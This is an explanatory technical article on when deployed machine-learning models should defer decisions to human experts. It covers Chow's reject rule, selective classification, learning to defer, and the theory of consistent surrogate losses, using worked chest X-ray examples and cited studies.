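# When a Deployed AI Model Should Hand a Decision to a Human

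## What it means for a model to defer

A machine-learning model defers when it hands a case to a human, who then decides it. Deferral suits work in which a model could safely decide some cases alone but not all, such as reading medical scans or screening card payments for fraud. Researchers have studied versions of deferral since the 1950s, though the first mathematical formulations did not include a human.

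Suppose a hospital uses a model to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. For each new image, either the model reports alone or a radiologist reports instead. The part of the system that answers "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" is the *classifier*, and the part that chooses between that answer and the radiologist is the *rejector*. The radiologist is the *expert*, which in this literature does not imply that they are always right. If the rejector lets the classifier answer 800 images out of 1,000, the system has a *coverage* of 80%. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use the terms classifier, rejector and expert, and give X-ray triage as one of their motivating cases. Their expert may also have information that the model lacks, for example because privacy rules keep it out of the model's input.

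Products close to this arrangement now exist. In September 2026 the company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports on normal breast-screening exams in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist, according to Blake (2026) in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. Exams the software does not classify as normal would still need human review.

### A fixed price for refusing

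The oldest formulation comes from C. K. Chow, who began with character recognition in 1957. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and derives a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. In the now-standard form, a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and refusing to answer carries a fixed penalty c.

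Let p be the probability that the most likely answer for an image is correct. Answering then has an expected loss of 1 − p, while refusing has a loss of c. The machine should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when p is greater than 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the machine needs to be more than 90% sure. It should answer for an image with p = 0.94, where the expected loss is 0.06, and refuse for one with p = 0.80, where the expected loss is 0.20.

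*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restricts c to values below one half, so that refusing is always better than giving an answer that is more likely wrong than right. With a higher c, the pneumonia model would never have reason to refuse, because the more likely of its two answers is wrong at most half the time. The cost can also vary from image to image. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost c(x) that depends on the input x. A hospital could set a higher cost for refusing at night, when radiologists are scarce, provided the input includes the hour.

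Chow's rule provably gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when a system has the true probabilities. Real systems estimate them, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when those estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the classifier gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 X-rays. It is well calibrated on them if 90 of those answers are right, and overconfident if only 75 are. Now set c, the penalty for refusing an image, at 0.15, and count each error as 1, so that the classifier answers whenever its stated probability is above 0.85. It answers all 100 images in both cases. The calibrated classifier makes 10 errors, for a total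 penalty of 10, compared with 15 for refusing every image. The overconfident one makes 25 errors and would have done better to refuse them all. Estimates of the expert can be tested the same way. Among images where the system estimates a 95% chance that the radiologist is right, the radiologist should be right about 95 times in 100.

Calibration alone does not make a good rejector. If one image in ten shows pneumonia, a classifier that gives every image a 10% chance of pneumonia is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help choose which images to hand to a human.

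Any rule that uses only the classifier's probabilities can also miss unfamiliar inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two grounds for refusing. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model refuses because it cannot recover the right answer for cases of that kind, perhaps because healthy and sick lungs look alike in them. In *novelty rejection*, it refuses because the case is unlike anything in the training data. Most ordinary classifiers learn the boundary between classes but not how common each kind of input is, so their confidence can signal ambiguity but not novelty. For example, a model trained on adult X-rays may give a confident answer on an infant's.

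Novelty of this sort often affects many cases at once. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system handles or the experts it works with in use and those in its training data. A new scanner or a change of radiologist can cause it.

### A fixed share of cases

Chow's cost c is often hard to choose. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting the cost of disengaging a car's autopilot relative to that of a driving error. Selective classification avoids this choice by having the user set either the minimum share of cases the machine must handle or its maximum error rate. The designer then optimizes the other.

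El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term and gave coverage and selective risk their usual definitions. *Coverage* is the probability that the model keeps a case, and *selective risk* is its average error on the cases it keeps. If the pneumonia model keeps 800 of 1,000 images and gets 16 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. Plotting risk against coverage gives a curve, and the user picks a point on it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) names the two versions of the task. *Bounded abstention* sets a minimum coverage and minimises risk, while *bounded improvement* sets a maximum risk and maximises coverage.

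Geifman and El-Yaniv built the bounded-improvement version for an already trained network. Their method ranks labelled images by the network's highest output score, then searches for the lowest threshold at which a statistical bound keeps the error under the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the network was right on 93.5% of images when it answered them all. With a target error of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96%. The bound holds with probability 99.9% if future images come from the same distribution as the labelled sample.

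Geifman and El-Yaniv use the scores only to rank images, so the scores need not be calibrated. If a network outputs 0.99 where it should output 0.8, the error doesn't matter as long as its safer answers still rank above its riskier ones. This makes selective classification easier to deploy than Chow's rule, which compares the probability itself with a threshold set by the penalty for deferring.

Setting the permitted error at zero can force a model to refuse every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that this can happen even without noise, when some classifier in the family under study is always right. If the family is finite, a learner with enough data can guarantee zero error and still keep most cases. But linear classifiers form an infinite family, and for some distributions of cases, any learner that guarantees zero error must refuse them all.

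Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the fixed-cost, fixed-risk and fixed-coverage formulations all lead to the same kind of strategy when the true probabilities are known. The machine uses the best ordinary classifier, computes the expected error of its answer on each case, and refuses when that error exceeds a threshold. It may have to decide at random on cases exactly at the threshold. The choice of formulation changes the threshold but not how cases are ranked by expected error.

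That order depends only on the model. In the 1,000-image example, selective risk measures errors on the 800 images the model keeps and excludes the other 200. If the hospital replaced its best radiologist with a trainee, neither coverage nor selective risk would change.

### The error of a particular person

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, in which the model's training objective accounts for the human decision-maker. The paper's premise is that when a model declines to decide a case, a person usually still has to decide it, and that person is better at some cases than at others.

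Write s = 1 when the system defers and s = 0 when it does not. The loss on one case is then

(1 − s) × (error of the classifier) + s × (error of the expert),

and training tries to make the sum over all cases small. In Chow's problem the second term is s × c. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives coincide if the expert's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an expert who is never wrong, once a constant charge for deferring makes up the difference. Chow's reject option is thus a special case of learning to defer, and using it in a hospital amounts to assuming that the radiologist is equally reliable on every image.

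One illustration is a model for detecting melanoma that does badly on tumours without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to the doctor because the model is uncertain about them. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them, since the best rule compares the model's chance of being right with the person's. Where the doctor is excellent, the model should hand over even cases on which it is fairly confident.

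That work tested its systems with simulated experts because real decision data was hard to obtain. The task with records of criminal defendants was to predict reoffending. The simulated expert was a second neural network with an extra piece of information about each defendant. In one test, the researchers flipped each of its answers about defendants below the average age with 30% probability. Systems that had learned to defer sent fewer of these younger defendants to the expert than systems with a plain reject option did. The best deferring systems were more accurate than either the classifier or the simulated expert alone. This is good evidence that the training method can find an expert's weakness when it is large and follows a feature in the data. The experiments don't show how well the method would work with a judge, whose mistakes may not follow any recorded feature.

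To model the person, the designer needs the expert's decision on each training case as well as the right answer. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, explain why working teams rarely have such records. Fraud analysts might review only the 5% of purchases on which the existing model is least confident, so their decisions are missing for most cases, and the cases they did see are not a random sample.

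A related problem is *selective feedback*, where the operator learns the right answer only for the cases that the model deferred. If the pneumonia model clears an X-ray and nobody reads it again, the hospital may never find out if the model was wrong.

### Deferral, advice and approval

Many systems with "a human in the loop" do not defer. When a machine only gives *advice*, a human decides every case with its help. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes software of this type, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 2026, that helps to detect and locate lung nodules and other abnormalities. However good its suggestions are, the software's coverage is zero because it decides no cases itself.

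In *approval*, the machine proposes a decision and a human can veto it. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) calls this human oversight and models the person as a function that returns "accept" or "reject" for each machine output. A radiologist who signs or rewrites machine-drafted reports works this way. Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary text for chest X-ray reports, could be used this way. The FDA has given it a status that speeds up review, but not yet permission to sell, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

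Deferral, approval and advice can fail at different points. With 1,000 X-rays and 80% coverage, deferral sends the radiologist 200 images, and no human sees a confident mistake among the other 800. Approval shows the radiologist all 1,000 drafts, so they can in principle catch any mistake. Whether they do depends on *reliance* (following the machine's advice or proposal) and on how carefully they are still checking by the nine-hundredth draft. Reliance also matters with advice, although there the person has to make a decision and cannot just let a draft through.

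In practice, deferral can be mixed with advice, as when a radiologist who receives a deferred image also sees the classifier's score. Leitão and colleagues warn that this combination can fail when a designer trains the classifier and rejector together. The classifier can then specialise in the cases it will keep and perform poorly on the rest, so its score is least reliable on the images the radiologist receives. This also puts the hospital at risk if the radiologists are away and the classifier has to handle every image. Training the classifier first and the rejector afterwards avoids both problems, but gives up any accuracy the specialisation would have brought.

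### Why deferral matters for oversight

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose output people could not check unaided or in full. Part of the difficulty is volume, since a fraud team cannot review every purchase and nobody can read everything that a large group of AI agents writes in a day. If people check only some of the output, the scheme needs a way to select it. If the AI system selects it by flagging the cases it is unsure of, the scheme contains a rejector, even if its designers don't call it that. The scheme's safety then depends partly on the rejector, because reviewers never see a harmful output that the system does not flag.

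Some output is also too hard for the reviewer to judge. The fixed penalty c is most misleading for such output, because it implies that the reviewer is equally reliable on every case. If the reviewer is weakest on the hardest cases, deferring more of them can add errors as well as work.

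## The best rule: compare the machine with the person

In learning to defer, the loss on each case is the error of whoever decides it, whether the machine or the person. If every error counts as 1, the average loss is the share of cases that the whole system gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag derived the rule that minimizes this share. Let x be the machine's input for a case, such as an X-ray image.

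The rejector's choice on one image has no effect on the loss on any other, so the designer can work out the best choice for each image separately. If the machine keeps image x, its best answer is the most probable one. Call the probability of that answer p(x). The expected loss is then 1 − p(x). If the machine defers, the expected loss is 1 − q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the expert is right on an image that looks like x. Deferring is at least as good as keeping when 1 − q(x) ≤ 1 − p(x), or equivalently when

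q(x) ≥ p(x).

This theorem assumes that the designer knows both probabilities and can use any function of the image as the classifier or rejector. Real classifiers fall short of the best possible one, but the rule keeps the same form. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved that for a fixed classifier, p(x) becomes the chance that this classifier is right.

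The comparison has to account for inconsistency in the experts' answers. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) showed that a designer who replaces varying human answers with their average gets a biased estimate of the loss. Suppose two radiologists measure a 6 mm nodule as 4 mm and 8 mm. Their average is correct, but whichever radiologist receives the case will be off by 2 mm.

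### Adding a price for the expert's time

Suppose the classifier is 80% sure of its answer on an image, and the radiologist is right on 85% of such images. The expected loss is 0.20 if the classifier decides and 0.15 if the radiologist does, so the system should defer.

That calculation ignores the radiologist's time. If each consultation counts as c errors, the system should defer only when q(x) − p(x) is greater than c. Setting c to 0.10 means the hospital would accept one more error to save ten consultations. Deferring then counts as 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 errors, which is more than the machine's 0.20, so the machine keeps the image. Under Chow's rule with the same c, the machine would have refused the image, because its 80% chance of being right is below the required 90%. The difference comes from the radiologist's 15% error rate, which Chow's rule leaves out.

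The consultation cost can vary from case to case, and some errors can count more than others. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states that, for any measure of loss, the classifier should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the consultation cost.

### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

Now let the loss be 10 for a missed pneumonia, 1 for a false alarm and still 0.10 for a consultation. The machine's 80% confidence is no longer enough to decide whether to consult the radiologist, because the decision also depends on whether the machine predicts that the patient is healthy or ill. The table gives the expected loss of each option, assuming that the radiologist is wrong 15% of the time for both sick and healthy patients.

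| Option | 20% chance of pneumonia | 80% chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Machine answers "no pneumonia" | 0.2 × 10 = 2.00 | 0.8 × 10 = 8.00 |
| Machine answers "pneumonia" | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Radiologist decides | 0.15 × (2 + 0.8) + 0.10 = 0.52 | 0.15 × (8 + 0.2) + 0.10 = 1.33 |

The system should defer the image that is probably healthy and keep the one that probably shows pneumonia. The radiologist would have to be right about 98.8% of the time to be worth consulting on the second image. The machine's own best answer also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At a 20% chance of pneumonia, answering "pneumonia" has the lower expected harm, even though it is probably wrong.

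The designer needs to know the radiologist's separate rates of false alarms and missed pneumonias, because an overall accuracy of 85% isn't enough to decide whether to defer. If all the radiologist's errors on the probably healthy images were false alarms, the expected loss from deferring would be 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. If they were all missed pneumonias, it would be 1.60, and the machine would do better to answer "pneumonia" itself.

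Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested unequal costs on 1,208 days of records from the Columbia River. Their classifier predicted whether the water was above 18°C, warm enough to harm salmon. They set illustrative costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the reviewer never errs, the system should defer a day it classes as safe when the chance of error is above 1%, and a day it classes as warm when that chance is above 33%.

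Without human review, the cost was about 2.6 units a day when the classifier always gave the more probable answer. Lowering the probability at which it declared a warm day cut this to 0.596. Yu and colleagues also kept the classifier's original answers and sent selected days to a perfect simulated reviewer. The cost was 0.567 a day when they selected days using a separate model's estimate of the risk of error, and 0.416 when they used the classifier's own confidence. Changing the classifier's answers alone therefore achieved most of the saving, so a fair test of deferral with unequal costs should let the machine adjust its answers too.

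The reviewer also had to be very good to improve accuracy, because deferral raises it only if the reviewer beats the machine on the deferred cases. In the version with the separate risk model, the machine was already right on 93% of the deferred days, because the system weighted misses heavily and so deferred many days that were probably safe. A simulated reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered the system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

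### Why low confidence is not enough

Many systems defer the cases on which the machine is least sure. Consider four X-rays, with errors again counted equally:

| X-ray | Machine's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance of being right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| B | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| C | 80% | 85% | +5 points |
| D | 90% | 99% | +9 points |

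If the radiologist has time for two images, a rule based on low confidence sends A and B. Image A is hard for both the machine and the radiologist, perhaps because it is blurred, so deferring it uses the radiologist's time without improving the result. Deferring B makes the result worse. The best rule sends C and D, the two images on which the machine is most confident. Okati and colleagues proved that, for any fixed classifier and any limit on the share of deferred cases, the best policy defers the cases where the machine's expected loss exceeds the human's by the most, and none where the human would do worse.

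Ranking cases by low confidence gives the same order if the expert is equally reliable on every case, as Chow's rule assumes. More generally, Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that confidence is enough when ranking cases by the machine's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second decision-maker. They studied small models that pass cases to larger ones, but the mathematics is the same for a human expert. The condition fails when the expert is a specialist who is excellent on some cases and poor on others. The simulated reviewers in the river study had the same accuracy every day, which favoured the confidence rule.

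The direct remedy is to estimate how likely the machine and the expert each are to be right. In the *confidence-comparison method*, the designer trains a classifier to predict the right answer, then trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right. For each new case, the rejector compares the two estimated probabilities and defers if the expert's is higher. This works only if both estimates are well calibrated.

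In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested this approach using doctors' recorded grades of retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar. Several doctors had graded each test photograph independently, and a grade agreed after discussion served as the right answer. The doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. The best division of the photographs between them reduced the error to about 3.5%.

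The algorithm was better on average, but the doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of the photographs. Such *complementary strengths* make deferral useful. Okati and colleagues proved that if consultations are free and people have a lower average loss than the machine on at least one group of cases that actually occurs, some deferral policy beats full automation.

Deferring photographs based only on the algorithm's uncertainty also beat both the doctors and full automation, though by less than comparing the two error estimates did. Ranking the photographs by the true difference in error rates, which a working system could not know, did much better than ranking them by the estimates, so better estimates could have lowered the error further. Some of the improvement came from using the time saved on the automated photographs to get more doctors' opinions on the rest. Because the doctors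 had graded the photographs in advance, the study does not show how they would perform if they received only the deferred ones.

### Information the machine lacks

An expert who has only the machine's input cannot be more accurate than the best possible classifier. Suppose 80% of images with a certain appearance show pneumonia. If a radiologist looks only at the images and answers "pneumonia" for a fraction a of them, their chance of being right is 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a), which is never more than 0.8. A radiologist who is right on 85% of these images must be using other information, such as the patient's history. If the radiologist has no other information, deferral can help only when the classifier is less accurate than the best possible one.

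An expert with information the classifier lacks can outperform even the optimal classifier, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Suppose half the patients with a particular hazy image have pneumonia, the other half have heart failure, and a blood test tells them apart. The best classifier given only the image is right half the time, however many images it trains on. A radiologist with the test result might be right 95% of the time. The rejector can make use of this without the blood test, by learning from past decisions that the radiologist does well on images of this kind.

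To imitate a case where the model sees less than the expert, Mozannar and Sontag hid the left part of every chest X-ray from their models, in training and in testing. They simulated an expert who was always right when the patient had a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and right 70% of the time otherwise. Hiding part of the image did not affect this expert's accuracy. Every deferral method's best performance fell, but methods that modelled the expert kept their advantage over one that used only the classifier's confidence.

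### Training the classifier for its share of the cases

Confidence comparison leaves the classifier unchanged, an approach Punzi and colleagues call *staged learning*. The alternative is *joint learning*, in which the designer trains the classifier and rejector together so the classifier can specialise.

Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which this matters. The data contain two groups of cases, and both the classifier and the rejector can only divide them with a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two features). A straight line separates the two answers well in the smaller group but not in the larger one, where some cases need a complicated curved boundary and others cannot be told apart using the recorded features. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, partly by using information that the machine lacks.

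A classifier trained alone has to reduce errors across both groups, so its line is a compromise that probably doesn't separate the classes in either. A good rejector can still send the larger group to the expert, but that leaves a poor classifier for the smaller one. Joint training can instead fit the classifier's line to the smaller group and use the rejector's line to divide the groups.

Suppose the larger group has 600 cases and the smaller has 400. A classifier trained alone might be right on 70% of each group. If the system defers the larger group to the expert, who gets all 600 right, the total is 600 + 280 = 880. A specialised classifier might be right on 95% of the smaller group and only 40% of the larger. On its own it would get 620 of the 1,000 cases right, compared with 700 for the ordinary classifier, but with the expert handling the larger group, the total is 600 + 380 = 980.

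Mozannar and Sontag then simulated 200 similar random problems, again with straight-line models. Joint training beat confidence comparison by 6.4 percentage points on average and roughly matched a system that was given each case's group. It did so only when the classifier's training ignored the cases that the expert got right. When those cases kept some weight, the advantage disappeared because the simple classifier was again being fitted to every case. Joint training can also miss a good solution. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a problem in which a straight-line classifier and rejector can together make no errors, yet neither confidence comparison nor the earlier joint methods found a good pair.

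Okati and colleagues give a general condition for when specialising helps. Each training case pulls a model's parameters towards values that reduce the error on that case, and training adjusts the parameters until the pulls cancel out. If the system then defers some cases, the pulls from the remaining cases no longer balance, unless those from the deferred cases cancelled out among themselves. When they don't balance, further adjustment would reduce errors on the cases the machine keeps, so a model trained for full automation is not the best one for a system that defers.

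### When separate training is enough

A sufficiently flexible classifier doesn't need to specialise. If it can learn the true probability of every answer on every image, its best answer to a kept image is the most probable one, regardless of which other images the system defers. Separate training then produces the same classifier as joint training, and comparing the classifier's confidence with a good estimate of the expert's chance of being right gives the optimal rule.

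One of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments comes close to this. They trained a neural network on about 25,000 tweets to recognise hate speech and offensive language, and simulated experts whose accuracy depended on whether a tweet was in African-American English. When the expert was weaker on those tweets, joint training reached 92.9% accuracy and confidence comparison 92.4%. A system that knew the expert's true accuracy in each group reached 93.2%. When the expert was weaker on the other tweets, confidence comparison did slightly better than joint training, with 90.6% accuracy against 90.4%.

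Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) varied the size of the model in *Learning to Complement Humans*. On CAMELYON16, a set of tissue images used to detect the spread of breast cancer, joint training improved a one-layer network by up to 20%. With deeper networks, it either matched separate training or reduced the loss by around 2%. Its advantage grew again when one kind of error counted more than the other.

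The choice also depends on how many training cases include the expert's decision. When all of them do, joint training can make better use of a small dataset. With 2,000 training images of everyday objects and a simulated expert who knew half the categories, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method was right on 70.1% of test images, against 62.3% for confidence comparison, which had to train two networks. But basic joint training can use only cases with a recorded expert decision, whereas a separately trained classifier can learn from every case with a known right answer. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) found that staged learning did better when cases without expert decisions outnumbered those with them, as they would for a fraud team whose analysts have reviewed only 5% of purchases.

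## Training the rule: surrogate losses and consistency

The best rule compares the machine's chance of being right on a case, p(x), with the expert's, q(x), but designers know neither number. They have only past records, each with an image, the right answer and the expert's answer. Finding the classifier and rejector that together would have made the fewest errors on those records is too hard in general, so designers train the pair by minimising a smoother substitute for the error count. Much of the theory of learning to defer is about which substitutes lead to good systems.

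### Why the error count is hard to minimise

Neural networks are trained in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work when the loss is a count of errors. If a system gets 120 of 1,000 training images wrong, a tiny change in one parameter will almost always leave the count at 120, so the program can't determine which direction would lower it.

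Other search methods also face a limit, because finding a good classifier and rejector together can be computationally hard even in a simple setting. Mozannar and colleagues studied problems with two possible answers, a straight-line classifier and a straight-line rejector, where some such pair is guaranteed to make no errors. They proved that no algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem can always find a pair that does noticeably better than coin-flipping, unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Without deferral, the same guarantee makes the task easy, because linear programming quickly finds a line that separates the two answers.

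The proof uses an expert who answers "no" to every case. The system then answers "yes" only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier predicts "yes", so a "yes" case has to lie on the correct side of two lines. Finding a good rejector and classifier is therefore as hard as learning a region bounded by two lines, which Khot and Saket proved hard in 2011. This is a worst-case result, and real data may be much easier.

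For small problems, Mozannar and colleagues gave an exact method, a *mixed-integer linear program*. For each training case, the variable r is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 otherwise, and t is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The classifier's error counts only if the system keeps the case, so it enters the total as (1 − r) × t. Solvers have difficulty with products of unknowns, but this product always equals the larger of 0 and t − r, which linear inequalities can express. Commercial software can then find the linear classifier and linear deferral rule that together give the fewest training errors. The designer can also add constraints, such as a limit on the share of deferred cases or equal error rates across demographic groups.

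In a simulation with 1,000 cases, the exact method got 11.2% of new cases wrong, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier training method. The best possible pair would get 7.5% wrong. The exact method fell short of that because it minimises errors on the training cases, not on new ones. It handles only linear models, and its running time grows with the number of training cases, so it suits only moderately sized datasets.

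### What a substitute has to do

A *surrogate loss* is a smooth training objective that replaces the error count. It is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions gives the best possible deferral rule.

A plausible loss can fail this test. Madras and colleagues trained their systems on the classifier's loss weighted by the probability of keeping the case, plus the expert's loss weighted by the probability of deferring it. Mozannar and Sontag extended this mixture loss to more than two answers and showed that the extension is not consistent. Their version uses the *log loss* for the classifier (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer) and the plain error rate for the expert.

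For example, suppose 60% of images with a certain appearance show pneumonia, and the radiologist is right on half of them. The classifier can be right 60% of the time, so the system should keep these images. But its lowest possible average log loss on them is 0.67 (using natural logarithms, as in the other examples here). Training favours deferral because 0.67 is more than the radiologist's error rate of 0.5, even though the two quantities are measured on different scales.

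In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, the mixture loss failed in the opposite direction, and the system learned never to defer. The network kept fitting its training images until its loss on them approached zero, while the expert's loss stayed the same.

### Deferral as one more answer

Mozannar and Sontag treated deferral as an extra class. If there are K possible answers, the network has K + 1 outputs, which are positive and add up to 1. The system chooses the option with the largest output, and if that option is "defer", the case goes to the expert.

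Write u(y) for the output on the right answer and u(defer) for the output on deferral. Let e be 1 if the expert was right on the training case and 0 if not. The loss is

−log u(y) − e × log u(defer).

The first term is the ordinary log loss. The second rewards deferral, but only on cases where the expert was right.

To see what training does with this loss, take 1,000 images that look the same to the network. Suppose 600 show pneumonia, 400 do not, and the radiologist was right on 750 of them. The total loss is

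−600 × log u(pneumonia) − 400 × log u(no pneumonia) − 750 × log u(defer).

The three options have 1,750 "votes" between them. Because the outputs must add up to 1, raising one means lowering another, and the loss reaches its minimum when no such exchange would help. The derivative of −w × log u is −w/u, so at the minimum, votes divided by output must be the same for every option. Each output is therefore the option's share of the votes:

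| Option | Votes | Best output |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 600 | 0.343 |
| No pneumonia | 400 | 0.229 |
| Defer | 750 | 0.429 |

The system defers, which is correct because the radiologist is right 75% of the time and the classifier could be right at most 60%. If the radiologist had been right on 500 images instead, the outputs would have been 0.400, 0.267 and 0.333, and the system would have answered "pneumonia".

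The general proof uses the same calculation. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁ to p_K and the expert is right with probability q, the best outputs are p₁/(1 + q) to p_K/(1 + q) for the answers and q/(1 + q) for deferral. Dividing every number by 1 + q does not change which is largest, so the system defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most probable answer. This is the best rule, so the loss is consistent.

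The designer never has to estimate q separately, and the loss uses only whether the expert was right, not which answer they gave. The designer can also derive an estimate of q from the outputs, though with a trained network the estimate can be above 1, which is impossible.

To handle unequal penalties, the method weights each option by the largest penalty on that case minus the option's own penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a missed pneumonia and 0.1 for a consultation. For a sick patient whom the radiologist diagnoses correctly, "no pneumonia" then has a weight of 0, "pneumonia" 10 and "defer" 9.9.

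Small changes to the loss can break the guarantee. One example is leaving the cases that the expert got right out of the classifier's part of the loss, which helped in Mozannar and Sontag's simulations with linear models. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 images show pneumonia, and the radiologist is right on half of those and half of the rest. The loss then counts 300 images toward pneumonia, 200 toward no pneumonia and 500 toward deferral. The system defers to the radiologist, who is right on 500 images, even though predicting pneumonia every time would be right on 600.

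### What consistency does not promise

The consistency proof assumes that the best outputs can be chosen for each image separately. A real model has one set of parameters for all images, so improving its output on one can worsen it on another. If the model cannot represent the best rule, consistency may guarantee very little. Mozannar and Sontag cite a result from ordinary classification with two answers. If no straight line separates the answers perfectly, a line trained with a convex surrogate loss can have an arbitrarily high error rate, even when another line would make few errors.

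The proof also assumes unlimited data. For finite data, Mozannar and Sontag bounded the error of a pair that makes the fewest possible errors on the training cases. The bound is looser when the expert rarely errs, because the records contain few mistakes that show where the expert is weak. For an expert who is wrong 2% of the time, 10,000 records would contain only about 200 mistakes.

Consistency describes the minimum of the loss but not how training reaches it. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limitation matters more as the number of experts grows, and that several consistent losses behave badly during training.

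### Finding a perfect pair when one exists

Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees about the models people use in practice. The *hypothesis class*, written H, is the set of functions that a given type of model can represent, such as all straight lines. A surrogate loss is *realizable H-consistent* if minimising it within H finds a classifier and rejector that together make no errors, whenever H contains such a pair.

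Mozannar and colleagues proved that the Mozannar–Sontag loss fails this test. Their counterexample has four groups of cases and three possible answers:

| Group | Share of cases | Right answer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | A | Right |
| 2 | 25% | B | Wrong |
| 3 | 12.5% | A | Wrong |
| 4 | 25% | C | Wrong |

The model is so limited that each of its four outputs can respond to only one group. A perfect system exists, in which "defer" responds to group 1, A to group 3, B to group 2 and C to group 4. But the loss penalises the model for not answering A on group 1, even when the system defers that group. Since group 1 is three times as large as group 3, training can lower the loss by making the output for A respond to group 1. No output then responds to group 3, so the system has to guess there and gets about 8% of all cases wrong. Making the outputs more confident does not help,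 because the perfect system's average loss never falls below 1.22, while the flawed system's can approach 0.69.

Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss that removes this penalty. Up to a constant factor, it is

−log [u(y) + e × u(defer)].

The new loss equals the ordinary log loss when the expert is wrong. It is zero when the expert is right and the network puts all its output on the right answer, on deferral or on any mixture of the two. Suppose the expert is right and the network gives deferral 0.95 and the right answer 0.05. The new loss is zero, but the older Mozannar–Sontag loss is 3.05 and would fall to 1.39 if the network split its output evenly between the two. The Mozannar–Sontag loss therefore discourages the network from deferring confidently, even when deferring is right.

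The proof that the new loss passes the test has two steps. First, if a perfect pair exists, scaling up its scores pushes the outputs toward 0 and 1 and the loss toward zero. Linear models and many neural networks allow this scaling. Second, on any case the system gets wrong, the quantity in the brackets is at most two-thirds, so the loss on that case cannot be close to zero. Driving the loss toward zero therefore eliminates errors. In the four-group example, only the perfect system's loss can now approach zero.

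This does not contradict the hardness theorem, because the new loss can be hard to minimise. The Mozannar–Sontag loss is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, in the network's scores. For a straight-line model, going downhill leads to its lowest point, but that point may correspond to the wrong system. The new loss has its lowest point in the right place but is not convex, so training may get stuck elsewhere. The hardness theorem rules out a convex loss that provably solves every straight-line problem with a perfect pair. In Mozannar and colleagues' own straight-line tests, ordinary training did reach zero training error.

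The cases in those tests came from a *mixture of Gaussians* (a set of bell-shaped clusters) and were divided by two random straight boundaries. One boundary determined which cases the system should defer, and the other determined the right answer for the rest. On the cases to defer, the right answers were random, so no classifier could learn them, but the simulated expert was always right. On the other cases, the expert was wrong 30% of the time. With enough data, the exact method and the new loss both came close to zero error.

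In the reported results on synthetic data with a perfect pair, the new loss reached 97.9% accuracy, while five of the six older methods reached between 87.0% and 91.8%. The sixth, Madras and colleagues' mixture loss, reached 99.2%. This fits Mozannar and Sontag's earlier proof that the mixture loss is realizable H-consistent, although it is not consistent. On synthetic data without a perfect pair, the mixture loss reached only 77.4%, compared with 87.9% for the new loss.

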